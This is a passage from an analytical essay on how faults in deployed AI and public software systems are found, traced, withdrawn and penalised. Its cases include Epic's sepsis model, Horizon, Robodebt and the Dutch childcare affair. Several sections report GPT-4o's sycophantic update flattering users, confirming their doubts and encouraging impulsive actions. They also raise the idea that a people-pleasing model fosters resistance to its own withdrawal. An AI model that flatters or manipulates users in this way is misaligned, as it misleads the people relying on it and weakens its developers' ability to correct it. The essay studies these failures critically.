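More complete forms would still miss many faults, because each report covers one patient. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program may be working perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, something is clearly wrong, but no single doctor has seen a malfunction to report. A program that works badly for one ethnic group can escape notice in the same way. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a tool useless may ignore it, and the manufacturer may never hear of the problem.

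Someone therefore has to look for such faults, and few manufacturers have committed to doing so. The review *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study in which only about 9% of FDA-approved AI models for health care had plans for surveillance after release. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, manufacturers reported no bias assessment for 91.3% of the devices it covered.

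Outsiders have trouble even finding out which devices to examine. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 regulatory databases from around the world. Most didn't label devices that use AI, and regulators typically kept approvals, injuries and recalls in separate databases. A researcher following one product may have to search for it under several names.

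Still, people do find faults without these reports. Ren and colleagues found no matching safety report in the American database or in notices from 18 European countries for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their study. The manufacturers may have learned of those faults from their own tests or from customers, but the search relied on product names and could have missed some reports.

A fault is much easier to notice when ordinary users can see it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April, and by Sunday it could tell from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million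 weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so complaints came quickly.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The model did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

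The trial with users was a poor check for this fault. People tend to like being agreed with, so sycophancy can raise a model's score. An audit that compared the health-care program's cost predictions only with actual costs would have had the same weakness. The expert testers had an independent standard, their own sense of how a good assistant should behave, and came closer to finding the fault.

### Tracing the fault to its cause

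OpenAI could trace the problem quickly because it had records of everything it had changed. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment. An outsider who could see only the model's answers would have had little chance of reaching the same conclusion.

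OpenAI did not have to finish its investigation before acting, because a company that has kept the previous version of a model can restore it without knowing exactly what went wrong with the new one. Knowing the cause matters more for the next update. After finding this fault late, OpenAI said it would test later versions for sycophancy before release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

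Outsiders had to trace the fault in the Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital program that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released it in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the first prominent independent test, was published three years later. In that test, when one patient developed sepsis and another didn't, the program gave the first the higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

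The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from hospital bills, which hospitals and departments fill in differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at about the time they recognised it, which is little help to a doctor who has missed it. Patient Safety Solutions reports that only 7% of patients with sepsis were missed by a clinician but caught by the program.

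This failure began early, because Epic chose the definition before any hospital used the product. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but rested on a definition that didn't reflect what mattered to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* summarises other independent tests, in which the program's score ranged from 47%, worse than guessing, to a respectable 83%. Good results at one hospital therefore didn't guarantee good results at another.

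Once doctors act on a program's warnings, it becomes harder to tell whether the program is at fault. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that a program can look less accurate because it helps doctors prevent illness. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would fall seriously ill without the program. It flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, and doctors prevent 30 of the 60 cases by treating the flagged patients. Then 70 patients fall ill, 30 of whom the program flagged. A hospital relying on its records would conclude that the program catches 43% of cases and that 15% of its alerts are right, when the true figures are 60% and 30%.

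The hospital can correct the second figure if it knows how many cases the alerts prevented:

true share of alerts that are right = observed share + (cases prevented ÷ number of alerts)

In the example, this gives 15% + 30 ÷ 200 = 30%. Illnesses that never happened are hard to count, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the number from how well the treatment works and how many more patients receive it now than before the program arrived. Their corrected figures stayed close to the truth in simulations. In a real hospital, it's hard to tell from records alone how well a treatment works, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first.

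A hospital could instead hide the program's alerts for a random group of patients and see what happens to them. This gives an accurate answer, but Ansari and colleagues point out that it may put patients at risk once the alerts are part of normal care. The test is easiest to justify before doctors rely on the program. If the hospital doesn't run it then, a manager who later sees accuracy fall may abandon a useful program or dismiss a real fault as a sign of success.

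### Changing or withdrawing the product

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI stopped much of the harm from the sycophantic update by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. By then, the update had been fully released for roughly four days.

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is a clear counterexample to the claim that late measures cannot work, but several things made it easy. The model ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so customers didn't have to install anything. The company also had a recent version to go back to, and users wanted it back. The restored model may still have had the fault. OpenAI said only that its behaviour was more balanced, and GPT-4o kept its reputation for pleasing people.

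Medical device recalls often stay open much longer. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls (59.3%) were still unresolved when their study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years. An open recall may mean that some hospitals still have the faulty device, or only that the paperwork is unfinished.

Epic did replace its sepsis program. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had started work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, so the study can't have been the original reason. Epic released the new version in 2022. It uses an internationally agreed definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

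The replacement is better but still raises many false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had first trained it on their own records. It ranked a patient with sepsis above a patient without it 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the original. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the replacement flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the original.

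These results may slightly overstate how well the new version performs. The researchers counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and tests for it. An alert could prompt those orders and so help make the program's prediction count as correct. But the number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

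The developer's correction reached only the customers who adopted it, and many hospitals have not switched. According to Epic, 95 health-care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. That was four years after the critical study and about three years after the replacement came out. Some may have found that the original works well enough on their patients. Others may lack the staff to retrain and test a new program.

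Wong and colleagues note that the ideal test would have run both versions silently, with doctors seeing alerts from neither. They could not do this because even hospitals that were ready to change needed the alerts for patient care. This reliance had made the product harder to evaluate as well as harder to remove.

OpenAI met stronger resistance when it tried to withdraw GPT-4o altogether. The model had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI removed it when its successor, GPT-5, launched in August 2025. Many users were furious. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports.

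Some users grieved as if a friend had died. A study of the protest, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), quotes one who wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". Others accused OpenAI of cruelty and said it had lost their trust. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found similar feelings in Japanese and English comments. One Japanese user had cried all morning. These studies draw on people who chose to post about their feelings, so they can't show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users.

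People protested for practical reasons as well as out of attachment. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost companion rather than a reasoned judgement about what the new model could do. But some commenters in the earlier study complained that GPT-5 reasoned badly or contradicted itself. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the old model back because some subscribers needed more time to move work, such as generating creative ideas, to the new one. A writer who has spent a year learning to get good results from one model has a practical reason to resist a new one.

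*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If this is right, a company that trains a model to please its users makes it harder to withdraw, and the users most affected by the fault may defend the model most strongly. The comments fit this idea but don't prove it, since people can also grow attached to a familiar product that doesn't flatter them.

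OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after its first attempt and with two weeks' notice. By then, The Decoder reported, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The share also understates how many would have liked to keep the model, because free users had already lost access to it. Some business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

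When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August, it was replacing an old product with a new one, not recalling it for safety reasons. It might have refused to bring the model back if it had considered it dangerous. The episode therefore shows that reliance makes withdrawal harder, but not that it makes withdrawal impossible. The extra months may have let most users adjust, but if the model was harming some of them, as families suing OpenAI allege, the delay also prolonged their exposure.

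The two decisions about GPT-4o differed mainly in how much users had to adapt. In April, OpenAI withdrew a version that people had used for days and restored one they knew, whereas in August it withdrew the familiar one. A company can make a product easier to withdraw by keeping an alternative available from the start, so that fewer people come to depend on a single version.

### What outlasts a withdrawn system

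Switching off a system stops it from making new decisions but does not end the effects of its past ones. *AI Debris* uses its title to mean anything a system leaves behind in an institution that continues to influence how people there make decisions. The paper describes the loss of skilled staff, records that still contain the system's judgements, and procedures that people designed around its output.

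The data a faulty product leaves behind may be the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a bank withdraws a program that wrongly marked many customers as likely fraudsters. If the marks stay in the customers' files, staff may keep refusing those customers loans. If the bank then trains a new program on the files, it will learn the old program's mistakes as if they were facts.

Something similar could happen with sepsis programs, though nobody has shown that it has. The four health systems that tested Epic's new version had all used the original, and they trained the new one on records of past patients. If those records date from when the original was in use, they may include antibiotics and tests that doctors ordered because of its alerts. The new version would then have learned partly from decisions that the old one influenced.

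Habits that people pick up from a faulty product are harder to trace than data. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon developed an experimental program that gave job applicants one to five stars. It was trained on ten years of hiring, mostly of men, and marked down applications that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the program because it could not reliably remove the bias, but recruiters had already been looking at its recommendations. They might have gone on favouring the kind of applicant it rated highly. *AI Debris* calls this an inference, because no independent auditor examined the program and Amazon published no review of what happened afterwards.

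The paper's other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is far better documented. Families still had debts and other losses after officials stopped using the system.

The paper also suggests questions an auditor could ask after a withdrawal. Do current records still contain classifications the system produced? Does any procedure still assume its output exists? Could staff do the work competently without it? Is anyone still suffering from one of its decisions, and who is responsible for putting that right? To answer these questions, the organisation would have to save the system's decisions before switching it off, compare its procedures from before and after, and keep a way for people to appeal.

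An organisation has good reasons not to carry out this review, because it would be collecting evidence against itself. *AI Debris* acknowledges this and doubts that many will volunteer. It proposes that large customers and regulators make the review a condition of a contract or licence, and that the law give some protection to those who report failures honestly, as it does in aviation. The proposal is untested, and the paper does not measure how much harm these leftovers cause or how much of it a review would prevent.

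Much of the work of correcting mistakes also depends on how the organisation kept its records from the beginning. Staff can later find and correct all of the program's classifications if they labelled each one as the program's when they entered it in a file. Without those labels, they will be unable to tell the program's mistakes from other entries when somebody discovers the fault.

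## Why did faults in public computer systems go uncorrected for years?

Faults in public computer systems went uncorrected for years because the institutions running the systems treated the output as proof and left the people it harmed to show that it was wrong. A company usually hears quickly when a product annoys its customers, but when an agency's program wrongly accuses someone of owing money, the complaint comes from a person the agency already suspects of cheating.

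Two of the systems discussed here, the British Post Office's Horizon and Australia's Robodebt, were ordinary software that did not use machine learning. They are relevant to AI governance because the damage came from officials relying on the software's output, and officials can rely on a language model's output just as easily.

### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999 to keep its branches' accounts. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and maintained it. Most of its users were subpostmasters, who are self-employed and often run a branch from their own shop. The Post Office took their contracts to mean that they had to repay any shortfall.

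Some of the shortfalls were not real. A fault found in 2005 at a branch in Callendar Square, Falkirk, could stop the branch's tills from sharing messages and make the system count one transfer of money twice. Another fault, in the version of the system introduced in 2010, hid a discrepancy from the subpostmaster but left it in the Post Office's central records. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office denied for years.

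A subpostmaster who disputed Horizon's figure still had to accept it to start the next accounting period. Anyone who signed for cash that wasn't there risked a charge of false accounting. In England and Wales the Post Office investigated these cases and brought most of the prosecutions itself, although it was also the supposed victim. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* gives the public inquiry's figures: about 1,000 people were prosecuted, only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, and 236 went to prison.

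Courts convicted so many people partly because they presumed that computers worked correctly. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they used its records. Since Parliament repealed section 69, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), a post from the London law institute IALS, traces this rule to a 1997 report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. According to EWI, a British body for expert witnesses, a defendant who can show that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden back to the other side, but the evidence of Horizon's faults was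 in the files of Fujitsu and the Post Office.

The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. In an invented example, 12,000 branches each produce one account a month, or 144,000 a year, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one account in 4,000, or 36 a year. If 36 subpostmasters also steal money each year, half of the people with a shortfall are innocent, even though the software gets 99.975% of accounts right. A system's general reliability is therefore weak evidence about the few accounts that end up in court.

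Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, tried and failed to overcome the presumption. He rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. When the Post Office sued him for about £26,000, he could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. In 2007 the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly. Castleton had to pay £321,000 in costs and went bankrupt.

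### Who knew about Horizon, and what finally worked

Staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew about faults in Horizon that the courts were not told about. In 2010, staff from both met to discuss the fault that hid discrepancies, and noted that news of it could reduce confidence in Horizon and affect cases in which subpostmasters were disputing its figures. That autumn a jury convicted Seema Misra, a pregnant subpostmistress, of theft without hearing about that fault, and she went to prison. In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office brought few new prosecutions after that, but it did not tell the people already convicted about his warning.

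Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* that Williams found senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors. Williams wrote that the Post Office nevertheless, for all practical purposes, "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

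There were many late measures besides the courts. In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, which reported a year later that it had found faults affecting 76 branches but no system-wide problem so far. The Post Office emphasized the second finding. It later ended the firm's contract, and a mediation scheme for subpostmasters collapsed. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*, a summary of part of the inquiry's hearings, reports that Sir Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, blamed civil servants more than politicians for how long the affair lasted. He believed that they and the Post Office were steering what ministers heard. Computer Weekly had published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009, with little effect.

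Each of these checks depended on the Post Office for its information, and most dealt with one subpostmaster at a time. A High Court lawsuit by more than 500 subpostmasters avoided both problems, because a judge could compare their experiences and the court made the Post Office hand over Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the first version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust". The Post Office settled for £58 million, but most of the money went on legal fees, as City AM reports.

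Even then, courts had to clear people one appeal at a time. They had overturned fewer than 100 convictions by January 2024, when more than 10 million people watched a television drama about the affair. Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act that May. It quashed convictions for theft, fraud and similar offences across England, Wales and Northern Ireland without requiring appeals. Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted that the Act would probably clear some guilty people too. The Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, which left them worse off than people who had never appealed.

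More than 14,000 people had received about £1.73 billion in compensation by the end of September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. For some people, redress took decades. In a February 2026 House of Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish said that a postmistress whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998 had received the letter overturning her conviction the previous Saturday.

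Nobody has yet officially settled who was to blame. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that the other five volumes of his report were "some months away" because he must first let the people he criticises respond. In *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, Rowe reported at the end of November 2026 that the final report was still outstanding and that police had interviewed 12 of their 15 main suspects. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), a post on a journalist's blog, says the police are waiting for the inquiry before they recommend charges, so the inquiry's delay is also delaying any charges.

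### Should courts still presume that computers work?

The presumption was still law when the House of Lords debated it on 10 March 2026, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it. Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but required them to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot said the minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Lord Keen, an opposition peer, complained that the government had had long enough to decide, since its call for evidence had closed in April 2025.

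New court rules could require prosecutors to disclose more about a computer's faults, but they would leave the presumption in place, as a speaker objected in the Parallel Parliament transcript. The debate also raised civil cases. Castleton's was a civil case, so a change to criminal procedure alone would not have helped him.

Defendants could have rebutted the presumption if the Post Office had disclosed what it knew. It did not, and disclosure depends on the honesty of the party that wants a conviction. There is still a reasonable case for keeping the presumption. Prosecutors rely on computers for everything from breath tests to phone records, and proving each one reliable would take time and money. The old rule was also a weak safeguard, because a certificate from someone responsible for the computer often satisfied it. But other countries manage with stricter rules. According to the minister's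 own comparison, which Arbuthnot read out, France requires digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

### Robodebt

Australia's government introduced a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, later known as Robodebt, in 2015 and automated most of it the following year. Australians on benefits report their income every fortnight, and a high income in one fortnight reduces the payment only for that fortnight. But the tax office held annual figures. The program divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

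Take a student who works for half the year, earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. For the other half she has no income and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 (these rates are simplified). She has followed the rules and owes nothing. But her annual income is A$26,000, so the program assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight:

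assumed overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year. People who move on and off benefits seldom have steady pay, so the method was least accurate for the group it was used on. Anyone could have worked this out before launch by checking a few sample cases.

Government lawyers had warned about a related problem in 2014, when they advised that the law did not allow officials to establish a debt by averaging alone. The government went ahead with the scheme and removed most of the human checking. Officials had previously treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and looked into about 20,000 cases a year. The automated scheme sent out about that many letters in a week. Recipients had to find payslips from years earlier to prove that they did not owe the money.

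Many of them complained, and newspapers took up their stories within months. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not decide whether the scheme was lawful. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. In individual cases, members of the tribunal's lower level ruled that averaging did not prove a debt, but these rulings were not published. The department chose not to appeal to the higher level, which would have published its decision, and kept using the method on everyone else.

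Victoria Legal Aid then looked for a case that could end in a public judgment. When its first client, Madeleine Masterton, went to court in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge little to decide. A second client, Deanna Amato, continued her case. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts by averaging alone. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people, of which the government had collected A$751 million.

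The government agreed to refund the money and, in 2020, to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. It agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025, after the royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and published evidence of what officials had known. A court case could stop the scheme four years after it began, and the money was fairly easy to return, but by then some people had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, according to their families.

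### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning, but the worst damage came from a rule that officials could have applied by hand. The authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and the parents pay part of the cost themselves. Officials read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any allowance. A family that received €10,000 and should have paid €1,000 itself, but had receipts for only €900, could have to repay the whole €10,000.

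From 2013 the authority used a risk-scoring model to help decide whom to check. Developers trained it on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and officials examined the highest-scoring applications. For part of that time, one of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The country's data protection regulator found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, found that the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly. They couldn't tell whether a high score came from something suspicious in the application or only from the applicant's foreign nationality, and might treat the score itself as grounds for suspicion, an example of automation bias.

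Officials suspected some families because of the childcare agency they used, rather than because of the model. In a well-known investigation from 2014, officials stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same agency. A better model would not have protected these families, but a fairer repayment rule would have limited the harm however officials chose whom to check.

Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the same all-or-nothing reading for years. Parents also had trouble getting their own files. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 for its treatment of the families in the agency investigation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and members of parliament did not see the memo for years.

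Outsiders broke the deadlock. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published leaked documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for more. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its strict reading. A parliamentary committee reported an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The authority has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The court could always have chosen the milder reading, so the timing of an appeal had not made it useless.

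### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, citing unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described that investigation as unpublished. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, so the account that follows could change if it does.

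The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as military. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017 and a football pitch beside it in 2018, so the error was at least seven years old when it led to deaths. An analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 came close to correcting the error, but recorded the changes in a system that was not connected to the main database.

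Planners used Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help rank targets. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven shortened much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not say why. The military had cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

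Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed the people who had supplied the system with outdated data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that nothing reported so far shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

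These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software can meet its contract while its users believe it does more, and the supplier and users then each leave the checking to the other. Only the investigation's evidence could show whether this happened at Minab, because it depends on what the planners believed and what they would otherwise have checked. Rushed staff with an old map might have made the same mistake without AI.

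According to a person the Los Angeles Times did not name, Palantir added a feature after the strike that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and it has already caught some anomalies. The feature may prevent another such strike, but the harm to the children in Minab was complete before anyone acted, which is the simplest of the five conditions under which a late measure fails.

### What can case histories show?

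Case histories show well how a mechanism works, because investigators can force institutions to hand over memos and emails that no experiment would produce. In these cases, the records show that people knew about the problems years before they were corrected. Nine years passed between the 2010 meeting about Horizon's hidden discrepancies and the High Court's ruling. Robodebt's averaging ended five years after the lawyers' advice, and the Dutch court changed its position more than two years after Palmen's memo. In all three affairs, the warning reached people who had a reason to ignore it, so more monitoring by the same institutions would probably have produced more ignored warnings.

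These scandals cannot show how often faults go uncorrected for years. Scandals become famous because correction failed, so a collection of them will make correction look nearly hopeless. Imagine 1,000 public programs, 100 of which have a serious fault. If officials quietly fix 95 of those within a few months, the other five could stay in the news for a decade, and a reader who knew only those five would conclude that agencies never correct their mistakes. Scandals can also understate the problem, because a fault that nobody ever discovers doesn't cause one.

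A few failures cannot show which feature of an institution caused the delay. British courts presume that all computers work, not just Horizon, and most convictions that relied on this presumption may be sound. To find out what makes correction slow, researchers would need a list of public systems that includes unremarkable ones. They could then draw a random sample, audit it for faults, and record how long each fault lasted after someone first reported it. Britain and the Netherlands already publish registers of algorithms that government bodies use. Such a register could supply the list, but somebody would still have to do the audits.

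## Can penalties after the fact change what developers do beforehand?

Penalties after the fact can change what developers do beforehand if developers expect a fault to cost them more than preventing it. This is the main reply to the timing argument. A court may order compensation years after a product's release, but a developer that expects such an order has a reason to run another test before releasing it. Drivers slow down near speed cameras for the same reason, although the fine would arrive weeks later.

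Whether later penalties change earlier decisions depends on what the people in charge expect. Little in the Post Office's first ten years with Horizon would have led its managers to think they would ever face penalties for the system's errors.

### When does a precaution pay for itself?

Economists call the effect of expected penalties on earlier behavior deterrence. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways to control accident risk. Liability makes a party pay for harm it has caused, while regulation requires it to take specified precautions beforehand. Shavell identified four factors that affect which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

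Liability has an advantage over regulation when the party creating a risk knows more about it than a regulator does, because that party can choose its own precautions. A developer usually knows far more than any official about its training data and test results. Liability also costs less to administer when accidents are rare, since courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors have to visit careful and careless companies alike. But it works badly if the party can't pay or is unlikely to be sued. Shavell concluded that liability suits everyday accidents, and that regulators should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) showed mathematically that neither liability nor regulation is enough alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and some injurers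 escape suit or can't pay.

AI products differ in how easily the people they harm can discover the cause and sue. The parents of a teenager who confided in a chatbot may find the conversations on his phone and take them to a lawyer. The Black patients whom the cost-predicting program ranked too low had no way of knowing it, so they had no reason to sue.

Suppose a company is about to release a tutoring chatbot that has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A $2 million test would reduce that chance to 1%. The value of the test to the company is:

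value = fall in the chance of harm × chance of having to pay × amount it would pay

| Situation | Value of the test to the company | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is certain to pay for all the harm | 4% × 100% × $100m = $4m | Yes |
| Victims sue and win only 40% of the time | 4% × 40% × $100m = $1.6m | No |
| The company has only $30 million | 4% × 100% × $30m = $1.2m | No |
| Both | 4% × 40% × $30m = $0.48m | No |

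The test prevents $4 million of expected harm in every row, so it is always worth running for the public. Courts could fix the second case by awarding two and a half times the harm, to make up for the suits that victims lose or never bring. But larger awards don't work on a company with only $30 million, because it can't lose more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000.

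The type of liability also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever a defect in its product causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a company with few assets a stronger reason to be careful, because reasonable care frees it from liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. If a court would accept the $2 million test as reasonable care, a company with more than $40 million would run it under negligence, but it would need more than $50 million to do so under strict liability.

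American courts often judge negligence with a similar calculation, the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, points out that the cost of a precaution is hard to define for AI. If a hospital buys a program because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, no amount of effort would let a doctor verify them. Htin therefore wants the law to focus on the developer, which can make a model easier to check for much less than it would cost every customer to check it unaided.

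Insurance could make small companies more careful, but they have less reason to buy it, since part of the premium covers losses they would never have paid themselves. It also works only if insurers can tell whether a customer is careful. They can easily confirm that a developer tested its product, but not that its managers took the results seriously. OpenAI, for example, tested its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and released it even though some expert testers had doubts.

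Delay weakens deterrence further. If the tutoring company expects to pay after five years, and discounts future money by 25% a year because it is short of cash, the $4 million in the first row is worth only about $1.3 million to it today. It would skip the test even if it were certain to pay in full. A company also can't set out to prevent a fault it doesn't foresee, although the prospect of paying gives it a reason to look for faults.

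### When users can check too

Courts are not the only source of penalties, because customers who discover that a product is unsafe can stop using it. *Trust or Check?*, the game that models trust as reduced monitoring, combines the two. Its developers choose between a safe system, which costs more to make, and an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Its users follow one of five strategies:

- Always use the system without checking it.
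- Never use it.
- Check every time, and keep using it only if it was safe last time.
- Check until it has been safe several times in a row, then trust it and check only occasionally.
- Check until it has been unsafe several times in a row, then give up on it and check only occasionally in case it has improved.

Over many rounds, users and developers tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most. In the paper's main example, a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its system, pays 0.5 to make it safe, and faces a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round and a safe one earns 3.5. If users check every time, the unsafe developer loses its users after the first of ten rounds and averages 0.39 a round. The penalty is the same in both cases, and it is far too small to deter anyone by itself because making the system safe costs five times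 as much.

With these numbers and only the first and third kinds of user, safety becomes the more profitable choice once about 11% of users check every time. The other 89% benefit without checking, which gives the users who do check a reason to stop. A safe record can therefore encourage the trust that later makes an unsafe product profitable.

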